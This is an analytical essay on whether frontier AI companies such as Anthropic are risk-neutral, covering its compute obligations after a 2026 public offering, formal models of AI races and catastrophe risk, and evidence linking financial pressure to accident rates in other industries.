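Amodei had already suggested that some companies were taking too much risk, in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He told Patel that some companies, which he didn't name, seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet".

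The heads of three rivals have said that they worry more about spending too little than too much. Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk for Google than overinvesting, partly because it could use spare infrastructure elsewhere in its business. Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was a higher risk for Meta. In November 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that a shortage would also do it more harm. He put its commitments at about $1.4tn over eight years.

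Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to invest up to $185bn in 2026, Meta up to $135bn and Amazon $200bn.

None of this shows that Pichai or Zuckerberg is more willing to gamble than Amodei. Google and Meta have large advertising profits and could survive a mistake that would bankrupt a start-up. OpenAI's position is more like Anthropic's, but Altman's statement was about how likely and how damaging a shortage would be, so a risk-neutral executive who shared his estimates could have written it. Chief executives also have reason to sound confident, since they need investors and suppliers to support their plans.

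### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's $900.9bn of obligations fall due over almost two decades. According to EconoTimes' account of the amended prospectus, the company must pay $70.7bn in the year after September 2026 and $451.6bn in total by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

The terms vary between suppliers. Most of the terms below come from the October prospectus, as reported by Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The Google figure comes from the November amendment, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

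| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about $121.3bn minimum | July 2033 | after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | $110.0bn minimum | April 2036 | after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn minimum | May 2033 | after a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix; it can also cancel undelivered capacity |
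| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments "regardless of actual usage", but its own customers have committed to spend far less. Kahn reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. In June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8bn of revenue not yet earned, less than a sixth of its computing and lease bill for the year from September.

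The total overstates how much Anthropic is bound to pay. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8bn of the commitments came with a right to cancel or depended on conditions such as a supplier raising money. But only $4.3bn of that falls due in the first year, so the near-term bills are mostly firm. For its own planned data centres, Anthropic secures buildings and power early but delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain".

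Long contracts may also be a precaution. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A company that feared losing access to computing power might sign a long contract even if it disliked risk.

### How bad a slump could Anthropic survive?

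Anthropic raised $91.6bn, before fees, in its November public offering and another $26.0bn by selling shares privately to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131bn on hand beforehand, which would bring its reserve to about $249bn.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68bn a year and its costs other than computing at about $23bn, excluding a non-cash charge for matching donations. If both stayed at that level and Anthropic cancelled no computing contracts, a rough calculation suggests it would run out of money late in 2030. If revenue fell by half, it would run out in 2029. This supports Amodei's statement to Patel that things would have to go "pretty badly" for the company to be in financial trouble. However, Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, and each would reduce this protection.

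Suppliers have also offered finance, but it may not be available when Anthropic needs it. Before the offering, Google had agreed to provide up to $20bn more and Amazon up to $15bn. Zinner notes that Google can defer money tied to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose access to it in a slump. The suppliers' own finances also depend partly on demand for AI.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI lost money

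Most of Anthropic's $80.7bn net loss for the first half of 2026 came from an accounting charge rather than a reckless gamble. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company recorded a $72.4bn charge because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. Rijo puts the operating loss, which excludes such charges, at $693m.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567m in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to a $2.0bn charge for matching donations and $5.0bn of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term capacity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn.

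Amodei told Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. But underestimating demand can also reduce profit, if the company rents the capacity it lacks at short notice. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and the company was paying a high price for extra capacity. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that computing cost it 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter.

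Kahn's figure of $9.7bn for research computing in the first half looks too high. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives $8.945bn as the total for all computing and infrastructure, so Kahn's figure probably includes other research costs.

OpenAI appears to have lost more than Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7bn and an operating margin of around −122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7bn. Anthropic's filings imply revenue of $4.7bn and an operating loss of $1.7bn, a margin of −35%. The companies may count their costs differently.

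In spring 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had missed targets, although it had just raised $122bn and demand was still strong. Altman had committed the company to paying hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. We can't tell from the size of OpenAI's loss whether it made a bolder bet than Anthropic or made a similar bet and had worse luck.

### One purchase, several explanations

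Suppose a company can buy either $200bn of computing power, enough to support $300bn of revenue, or $667bn, enough to support $1tn. Both options use the ratio of computing cost to revenue in Amodei's illustration. Customers will spend $1tn if demand is high and $300bn if it is low. Before other costs, the small purchase makes a profit of $100bn in either case. The large one makes $333bn if demand is high and loses $367bn if it is low.

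If the chance of high demand is 50%, the large purchase loses $17bn on average, so a risk-neutral company declines it. If the chance is 70%, the purchase earns $123bn on average and the company accepts. But if failure would also destroy $500bn of future value, the average at 70% falls to −$27bn and the company declines. If the owners can lose no more than $50bn and someone else bears the rest, they gain $142bn on average even at a 50% chance, so they accept.

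Risk aversion could also explain a refusal at 70%. With exponential utility, any company with a risk tolerance below about $2.3tn would decline. The table shows how likely high demand must be before different companies choose the large purchase:

| Company | Chance of high demand needed |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, with owners' losses capped at $50bn | 39% |
| Risk-neutral, and would earn nothing from the small purchase because a rival buys more | 52% |
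| Risk-neutral, with nothing else at stake | 67% |
| Risk-neutral, and failure destroys a further $500bn | 81% |
| Risk-averse, with a risk tolerance of $230bn | 91% |

The $230bn is the risk tolerance that an Anthropic founder with nearly all her wealth in the company might want it to have. If she and a risk-neutral investor both put the chance of high demand at 50%, they would both choose the small purchase, so an outsider could not infer from that choice which of them was risk-neutral. Amodei put the chance of the technology arriving within one to three years at about 50%, and the revenue could take longer. A risk-neutral company with those beliefs would therefore decline the large purchase.

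An acceptance is just as hard to interpret. A company might make the large purchase because it puts the chance of high demand at 85%, or because it puts the chance at 40% and expects its suppliers to bear most of the loss. Anthropic's shares are worth more than all its obligations, so its owners appear to have a lot to lose, but much of that value would disappear in a slump that left the company unable to pay.

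Patel's suggestion that the geniuses could work on AI research also affects the calculation. If demand is low, about $233bn of the capacity meant for customers sits idle. If the company could use it for research worth as much as the capacity cost, the large purchase would earn about $100bn on average at even odds, the same as the small one. Amodei's point about diminishing returns is a reason to expect the research to be worth less than that, and its benefits might also come too late to pay the bills.

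### What planning for the 10th percentile means

According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a lower-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can meet its obligations if demand falls short. Demand has about a 90% chance of exceeding that scenario.

This would be very cautious if it meant that Anthropic bought only enough capacity for that scenario. At the ratio in the example, each extra $2 of capacity brings in $3 if customers use it. A risk-neutral company should keep buying as long as the chance of that is above two-thirds, which means buying enough for the 33rd percentile of demand. It would stop at the 10th percentile only if each dollar of unneeded capacity caused another $3.50 of harm, for example by making bankruptcy more likely.

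But Amodei may have meant that Anthropic buys more than this and then checks that it could still pay its bills at the 10th percentile. That would be much less cautious, because Anthropic could still have almost a one-in-ten chance of being unable to pay. EconoTimes' summary fits this reading better, but it doesn't say how far below the 10th percentile demand could fall before Anthropic couldn't pay.

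### What evidence would settle it

A company's internal forecasts would be the best evidence of its attitude to risk, provided it made them before choosing how much to buy. If Anthropic had put the chance of high demand at 60% and declined the large purchase in the example, risk neutrality would explain its choice. If it had put the chance at 75% and still declined, it must have feared the costs of failure or disliked risk. An outsider would need the full range of forecasts, since a single best guess leaves out the chance of disaster. Forecasts written for investors are less useful because the company has a reason to make them look good.

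A company's cancellation terms would show how much it pays for flexibility. Suppose a year of computing power costs $10bn under a fixed contract, or $12bn under one the company can cancel for free before the year starts. A risk-neutral company should choose the cancellable contract only if it sees more than a 17% chance that it won't need the capacity. If its forecasts put the chance at 5% and it still pays the extra $2bn, it is probably protecting itself from something worse than wasting $10bn. Anthropic says its short-term capacity costs significantly more, but the filings quoted here don't give comparable prices. Anthropic may also have had no alternative if long-term capacity could not arrive in time.

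Hedges offer similar evidence. Kahn reports that Anthropic has increasingly offered businesses lower prices for signing multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending. If the discounts cost more than the extra business they bring in, Anthropic is paying to make its revenue more certain. It might do so because its leaders dislike risk or because they are risk-neutral and want to avoid the costs of financial distress.

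The November offering could help separate those two motives because it nearly doubled Anthropic's cash, which makes distress less likely. If fear of distress was restraining the company, it should now order more capacity on the same forecasts and offer smaller discounts for guaranteed spending. If its leaders simply dislike risk, the extra cash should matter less. However, the forecasts may also change, because the strong first day of trading could make the company's leaders more optimistic. The shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

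Borrowing costs would show how likely lenders think a company is to fail. Suppose a company pays 10% on a one-year loan when the riskless rate is 4%, and lenders expect to recover 40% of what they are owed if it fails. The interest rate implies about a 9% chance of failure. Because this is a risk-neutral probability, the lenders' real estimate is probably lower. If the company itself forecasts a 1% chance, its borrowing may reflect optimism. If it forecasts a 9% chance and borrows to build more anyway, its owners may be counting on lenders to absorb the losses.

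Some of Anthropic's suppliers also borrow to build the capacity it has ordered, so their interest rates could indicate how lenders view demand. Cape Fear Advisors quote an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely" closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk's company competes with those suppliers. If he is right, lenders had become much more worried about demand than the companies placing the orders.

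## How much do models of an AI race depend on risk neutrality?

Models of an AI race depend heavily on risk neutrality if companies choose how fast to develop, because each company then weighs each increase in danger against the value of the prize, and a risk-averse company values a large prize less than a risk-neutral one does. The assumption matters much less if companies choose only whether to go first. For that choice, a company may only need to know that winning is better than losing, which is true whatever its attitude to risk.

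### How the assumption enters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later papers on AI races cite. Each of n teams has a capability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's utility is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

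Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cut also adds a chance of ε/n that the team wins and causes a disaster. These effects balance when

s = μ/(en),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

The teams maximise expected utility, so the formula allows any attitude to money. Risk neutrality enters when someone works out e from sums of money. Suppose there are three teams, μ is 1, a losing team ends up with a quarter as much money as the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. For risk-neutral teams, losing is worth a quarter as much as winning, so e is 0.75. If utility is the square root of money, losing is worth half as much as winning, and e falls to 0.5. If utility is the square of money, which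 makes the teams risk-seeking, e is about 0.94. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Risk-seeking (square) | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 64% | 56% | 33% |
| Only their own capability | 74% | 70% | 63% |
| Everyone's capability | 73% | 67% | 53% |

Risk aversion lowers the danger in every row of the table, by 22 percentage points when teams know nothing about capability but by only about 8 when each team knows just its own.

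Sharing the prize has a similar effect to risk aversion, because it also narrows the gap between winning and losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes. If teams value donated money half as much as money they keep, a promise to donate half the prize lowers e from 0.75 to 0.5. Risk-neutral teams would then be exactly as careful as the square-root teams in the table.

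### Gan's model of three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs chooses what share x of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A larger x brings forward the date T(x) when the lab reaches the end of the period, but usually increases the danger because safety researchers have less time to learn.

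A lab's payoff is

exp(−average H) × exp(−rT) × (B + Πp).

The first term is the probability that no catastrophe occurs, where H is the total hazard accumulated at each lab's chosen speed, averaged across the labs. A catastrophe at any lab leaves every lab with nothing. The second term discounts the payoff at a monthly rate r. In the last term, every surviving lab keeps a stake worth B, and the lab that wins commercial leadership also gets a prize of Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by exp(κ). The labs are risk-neutral because their payoff depends only on their expected stake, B + Πp, where p is the probability of winning.

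Let V be the amount of hazard that the industry avoids for each month that all the labs delay. Racing labs settle at the speed where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB).

The baseline has three labs, with r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and Π = 3B. A lab that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25% because it discounts its payoff less. Its chance of winning also rises by about 1.67 percentage points, which adds 0.05B to an average stake of 2B, a gain of 2.5%. The extra speed raises the industry's hazard by only a third of V, since the other two labs have not sped up. Each lab therefore speeds up until a third of V equals the combined gain of 2.75%, which makes V about 8.3%.

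If a rule sets one speed for all three labs, going faster doesn't improve any lab's odds of winning. The labs' combined payoff is highest when V equals the discount rate of 0.25%, so the rule makes them much slower.

At the racing speed, the labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule, they spend 0.06% and take 69 months, and the chance is 6%. The racing figures are scenario inputs, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the 50% share and set κ so that racing labs would choose it. The figures for the common rule follow from those choices.

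### The same race with cautious labs

Gan mentions that attitudes to risk affect contests, citing Skaperdas and Gan, but does not vary them in his model. The calculation below uses his results for prizes of different sizes, but it is not his.

In the baseline, the winner ends with 4B and each loser with B. Under square-root utility, the winner's stake is worth only twice as much as a loser's. The prize's share of total value therefore falls from 0.50 to 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and the labs stop speeding up when V reaches 4.5%. For a prize share of 0.25, Gan finds that the labs spend 8.4% of their computing power on research and that the chance of catastrophe is 48.7%.

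If the labs are risk-seeking and their utility is the square of money, the winner's stake is worth 16 times a loser's and the prize share is 15/(15 + 3), or about 0.83. Gan finds that labs already spend the maximum of 95% on research when the share is 0.75, so these labs would also spend 95%.

| Labs | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
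| Risk-seeking (square) | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Risk-neutral | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Risk-averse (square root) | 8.4% | about 29 months | 49% |
| Care only about surviving | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Any of these, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If labs have square-root utility, about 38% of the gap in danger between the risk-neutral race and the common rule closes. No amount of caution closes the whole gap, because even labs that cared only about surviving, and so gained nothing from winning, would discount the future, and each would ignore most of the benefit that its own delay brings to the others.

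The result depends on holding κ fixed. Suppose instead that someone observes labs spending 50% of their computing power on research and chooses κ to match. Only the product of κ and π affects the labs' speed, so halving π doubles the estimate of κ to 0.15, and the race again takes 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With the higher κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 6 instead of 2.5. We therefore can't tell from speed alone whether the labs are risk-neutral or are cautious but gain more from a head start. The risk-neutral assumption affects the forecast only if the estimate of κ comes from other evidence, such as how much business companies gain by releasing a model early.

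The calculation also discounts utility instead of money. If it discounted the money first and then took the square root, labs would stop speeding up at 4.1% instead of 4.5%, a small change.

Risk attitudes matter less if AI is less dangerous. In another version of Gan's model, the race has a 25% chance of catastrophe. Racing labs then settle where V is about 1.7%, and only a little over half of that comes from the contest. Square-root utility would lower V to about 1.2%, a 28% cut, compared with 45% in the baseline.

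### What a catastrophe is worth to the labs

The calculation also assumes that a catastrophe has a utility of zero, the same as ending up with no money. This is easy to apply to square-root utility because the square root of zero is zero. But square-root utility is only mildly risk-averse. It gives a lab a risk tolerance of twice its stake, far above the one-sixth of book equity that Howard found among executives.

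With logarithmic utility, risk tolerance equals the stake, and the utility of having nothing is minus infinity. Giving catastrophe a utility of zero would then make it as bad as ending up with $1, or with $1bn if we happened to measure money in billions. We therefore have to decide what sum of money a lab would consider as bad as a catastrophe. Applying logarithmic utility to Gan's baseline gives very different races:

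| Sum as bad as a catastrophe, as a share of a loser's stake | Prize share | V at which labs would stop speeding up | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 2.1% | below 33% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 4.5% | 49% |
| 63% | 0.50 | 8.3% | 75% |
| 80% | 0.67 | 10.9% (not reached) | 81% |

In the last row, the labs reach the 95% limit on research before V gets to 10.9%. They are more risk-averse than square-root labs, yet they race faster than risk-neutral ones. If losing the race seems nearly as bad as a catastrophe, a lab gains little by slowing down. That assumption might suit a lab that would keep much of its value after an accident, but it is a strange one to make about extinction.

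The problem gets worse if risk aversion is even stronger. If utility is −1/x, every sum of money has negative utility, so a catastrophe assigned a utility of zero would be better than any amount of money.

Economists who study the value of life have to make the same choice. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin*, how much someone values being alive relative to being dead determines what risk of death she will accept for higher consumption. We can't infer that value from a lab's choices between sums of money.

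### When the size of the disaster doesn't matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competitors may race even when they expect to lose by it. He models two risk-neutral states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs I. With probability q the AI is safe, and the state that deploys it gains V while the other gains nothing. Otherwise, a disaster costs each state D. The payoffs are

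leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: −(1 − q)D.

The expected cost of disaster is the same for both, so leading is better whenever qV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose q is 80%, deployment costs $0.1tn, safe AGI is worth $0.5tn and a disaster would cost each state $4tn. The leader loses $0.5tn on average and the follower loses $0.8tn, so each state would rather lead. If the disaster cost $8tn, the average losses would be $1.3tn and $1.6tn, so leading would still be better by $0.3tn. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes that are large enough to make leading better than following but too small to give the leader a positive expected value. With a $4tn disaster, the region runs from about $0.13tn to $1.13tn.

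Risk aversion doesn't remove this result if the disaster is extinction. Both states would be destroyed whichever of them deployed the AI, so the disaster has the same utility for a state whether it leads or follows, and still cancels out. Leading and following differ only if the AI is safe, when the leader gains V − I and the follower gains nothing. Any state that prefers more money to less would therefore choose to lead if V is greater than I. The suicide region may even be wider for risk-averse states, because they would need a larger prize to prefer deployment to a world in which nobody deployed.

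Risk aversion can matter if the disaster is one people would survive. The leader would then suffer the disaster after already paying for deployment, and a risk-averse state values an extra dollar most when it is poorest. With exponential utility, a state in the example would still choose to lead if its risk tolerance were $5tn, but at $1tn it would refuse, however large the prize.

Tan's conclusion depends much more on his assumption that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy the AI anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If neither deployed it, both would avoid the expected loss. Tan contrasts his model with a study for RAND, a research organisation, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon examined the choice before a race begins. They found that both sides may hold back if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan also compares the payoffs at a single moment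 and leaves the value of waiting for a safer system to future work.

If a state believes that it is the safer developer, the cost of a disaster no longer cancels out. If it puts its own chance of building safe AGI at 80% and its rival's at 70%, leading lowers the expected cost of a $4tn disaster by $0.4tn, on top of the $0.3tn advantage it already had. The worse it thinks the disaster would be, the more reason it has to race, so a state that was very averse to disaster might be more eager to deploy first. If both states believed that they were the safer developer, at least one would be wrong.

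Achieving AGI can also have a negative expected value for companies when they divide their resources between speed and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### When companies can slow down together

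Companies may be able to avoid a race if they can watch and respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that research. The firms can avoid all danger by "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety research does.

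Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β. Suppose that the hazard is the same whenever AI is ahead of safety, and that firms respond only to the current state of the race. If the hazard is below

(1 − g)(α − β),

the firms cannot keep pacing. If it is above

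(1 − g)α,

permanent racing is not stable. Between these levels, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

A firm at top speed makes 1 − g more progress than it would by pacing. If both firms race, each gains α − β from every unit of that extra progress. When the hazard is lower than this gain, a firm does better by racing even if its rival also races. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up all of α, so the hazard must be higher before slowing down alone is worthwhile.

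Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so a year at top speed raises a firm's profit by about half and cuts its rival's by about a quarter. The two hazard levels are then 5% and 20% a year. If firms are risk-averse, with utility at any moment equal to the square root of profit, α and β are halved and the levels fall to 2.5% and 10%. If utility is the square of profit, the levels rise to 10% and 40%.

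At a hazard of 15% a year, risk-neutral firms could either race or pace, while permanent racing is unstable for firms with square-root utility. At 7%, both kinds of firm could race or pace. Risk aversion makes pacing possible over a wider range of hazards, but it doesn't ensure that either firm trusts the other to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that trust is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models before releasing them, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

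In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can't start again. When firms can see each other stop, neither continues past the point where the added chance of disaster exceeds the percentage increase in its profit from further progress, even if its rival has stopped. Suppose another year of development would raise profit by 10% and carry a 7% chance of disaster. A risk-neutral firm may continue, but a firm with square-root utility should stop, because 10% more profit raises its utility by only about 5%.

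Fudenberg and Koh emphasise that competition can cause excessive risk-taking "even with risk-neutral, patient agents". Firms may keep going until disaster occurs if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or think the rival probably never will. Better monitoring could therefore prevent a race that neither firm wants, even if their attitudes to risk stay the same.

### One cautious company among bold rivals

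The examples so far assume that all competitors have the same attitude to risk. Caution may achieve much less if only one company is cautious. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs limits research to 10% of its computing power, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 46%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%, whereas it would fall to 52% if all three followed the limit. A single lab with square-root utility might choose a somewhat different share, but its caution would probably make a similarly small difference.

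The most reckless company may determine how much danger every company accepts. In a model by Polborn (2025), all players choose the same level of dangerous activity, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels are stable. If a risk-averse company behaves like one that values the prize less, adding such companies to a race would not make it safer as long as one reckless rival remained.

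These models also differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn finds that adding players beyond two reduces recklessness, but in Gan's baseline the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. In Gan's model, each additional lab gives the others one more rival from whom they could take the prize.

A company may also race because its rivals do, whatever its own attitude to risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that a rival's last move predicted participants' unsafe choices even after controlling for each participant's measured attitude to risk.

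## Does caution about money make a company careful about accidents?

Caution about money makes a company more careful to prevent accidents that would cost it a lot, provided it can afford to. But when prevention delays revenue that the company needs to pay its bills, the same caution can make it less careful.

Suppose an accident would cost a company $10bn, and extra testing would cut the chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would save $50m on average, so a risk-neutral company would pay up to $50m for it. A risk-averse company with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $5bn would pay up to about $152m.

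Suppose a company worth $500bn has a large computing bill coming due. If it finishes testing its next model, revenue will arrive late, and there is a 4% chance that the company cannot pay the bill and fails. Releasing early cuts that chance to 1% but adds a 1% chance of an accident that would destroy the company and do $5tn of harm to other people. The rushed model would also earn less, so the company would be worth $485bn if it survived.

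A risk-neutral company finishes testing because that is worth $480bn on average, compared with about $475bn for an early release. A company with a risk tolerance of $100bn values finishing testing at $307bn and an early release at $359bn. Its fear of ruin therefore leads it to release early, which adds $50bn of expected harm to others.

The same fear might have prevented the problem a year earlier, by leading the company to order less computing power and so keep its bills small. How caution about money affects safety therefore depends on whether the company has already signed its contracts. Once it has, caution gives it a reason to bring in revenue sooner.

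### What happens to safety when money is short

The best evidence comes from industries where accidents are common enough to measure. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched American injury records with the accounts of 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, workplace injuries were 5.6% more frequent the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% more frequent.

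Debt might not cause the accidents, since companies with dangerous machinery can borrow more by using it as collateral. So Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, the United States let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007, credit became scarce just as some companies had a lot of debt to renew. Rising oil prices also gave oil companies more money to spend at their other businesses.

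In all three tests, injuries moved in the opposite direction to cash. The estimated changes in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow were 8.7%, 11.9% and 8.4%. Each test has weaknesses. The companies hit by the credit crisis already differed from the others, and the oil comparison includes only 19 oil companies. But the three events were unrelated, so the results are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

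Safety spending is easy to cut because the savings are immediate, while the benefits of keeping it come slowly and are hard to measure. US investigators partly blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, on a decision made under cost pressure not to replace a worn valve. A manager who is short of money has the same reason to cut the testing of an AI model, and the benefits of testing are even harder to show because there is no yearly count of catastrophes for it to reduce.

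Pressure from lenders can make a company's finances safer while making its operations more dangerous. Banks apparently kept the most indebted oil companies in Gilje's study from gambling. But *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke loan conditions and creditors pushed them to cut costs.

Airlines are a closer comparison for accidents that harm customers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4% lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is imprecise, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management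 simply explains both the profits and the safety.

The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest. She suggests that the largest may have had easier access to money, or that federal inspectors may have watched them more closely. If access to money explains the difference, her result is more worrying for an AI start-up than for Google. If inspection explains it, Google's wealth is less reassuring, because frontier AI has no inspection system as well established as the one for airlines.

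A later study by Madsen found a different pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goals, and each 10% deviation from the goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Perhaps managers trim safety spending when a small saving would let them reach a target. If so, an AI company with plenty of cash might still cut testing to meet a revenue forecast.

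These effects are modest. A large change in a company's finances changed its accident rate by around a tenth, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Anthropic also has roughly $249bn in reserve after its offering, so it is not short of money in the way that the companies Cohn and Wardlaw studied were. In a race, time may constrain it more than money. It can hire more testers, but some tests take weeks, and money can't recover the lead it loses while it waits.

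### Companies with more to lose

A company with a valuable future has a reason to avoid accidents even if it is risk-neutral. Suppose a shortcut would earn $2bn but add a 0.5% chance of an accident that destroys the company. A company worth $1tn would lose $5bn on average, so it would refuse the shortcut. If competition had cut its value to $200bn, it would lose only $1bn on average and would take it. The company would refuse at any value above $400bn, because its average loss would then exceed the $2bn gain.

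*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) used this idea to explain why American banks got into trouble in the 1980s. The government had insured deposits for about 50 years at a price that did not depend on how much risk a bank took. Banks therefore had a reason to take risks all along, yet major problems appeared only in the early 1980s. Keeley hypothesized that banks had earlier held back because a bank that failed would lose its charter, the licence that let it earn profits with limited competition. As competition increased, charters lost value, and banks made riskier investments and held less capital to absorb losses.

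An earlier draft, Keeley (1988), describes the sample as 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Keeley estimated the value of a bank's charter using the ratio of the market value of its assets to their book value. *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006) reports that he found this ratio fell sharply during the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s.

How much a valuable charter restrains a bank's risk-taking may depend on the period. In preliminary work, Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that the restraint was strong in the late 1980s, when charters were worth little, and weakened later even though charters had gained value. They think higher capital and stricter supervision had by then replaced much of its effect. AI companies have no capital requirement, so the value of their future profits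 matters more as a restraint.

Anthropic was worth about $1.4tn at its offering price, so it would have a great deal to lose from an accident, which gives it a reason to be careful. A price war could remove much of that reason by lowering the company's value, even if nobody's attitude to risk changed.

But a bank with a protected charter could keep its profits mainly by staying in business, while an AI company may also have to stay ahead of rivals. If the shortcut in the example also lowered the chance of losing the whole market to a rival by 1 percentage point, the $1tn company would gain $10bn and lose only $5bn from the added danger. The $200bn company would gain $2bn and lose $1bn. A more valuable future gives a company more to lose from both accidents and rivals, so it restrains the company only if accidents are the greater threat.

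### Prevention that benefits someone else

A company counts only its own losses when it decides how much to spend on preventing failure. As discussed earlier, this leads to too little care when an accident could cause losses greater than the company's assets. *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) gives another reason for too little care, which applies even to a company that can pay all its liabilities.

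In the model, a company spends money to raise the probability of a good outcome, in which it produces more efficiently. The bad outcome might be a breakdown or a design fault. The company is large, meaning that its customers and workers could not get equally good terms elsewhere if it failed. When it succeeds, it produces more, so prices fall and wages rise. Shareholders do not receive these gains to customers and workers, so they have no reason to pay for them.

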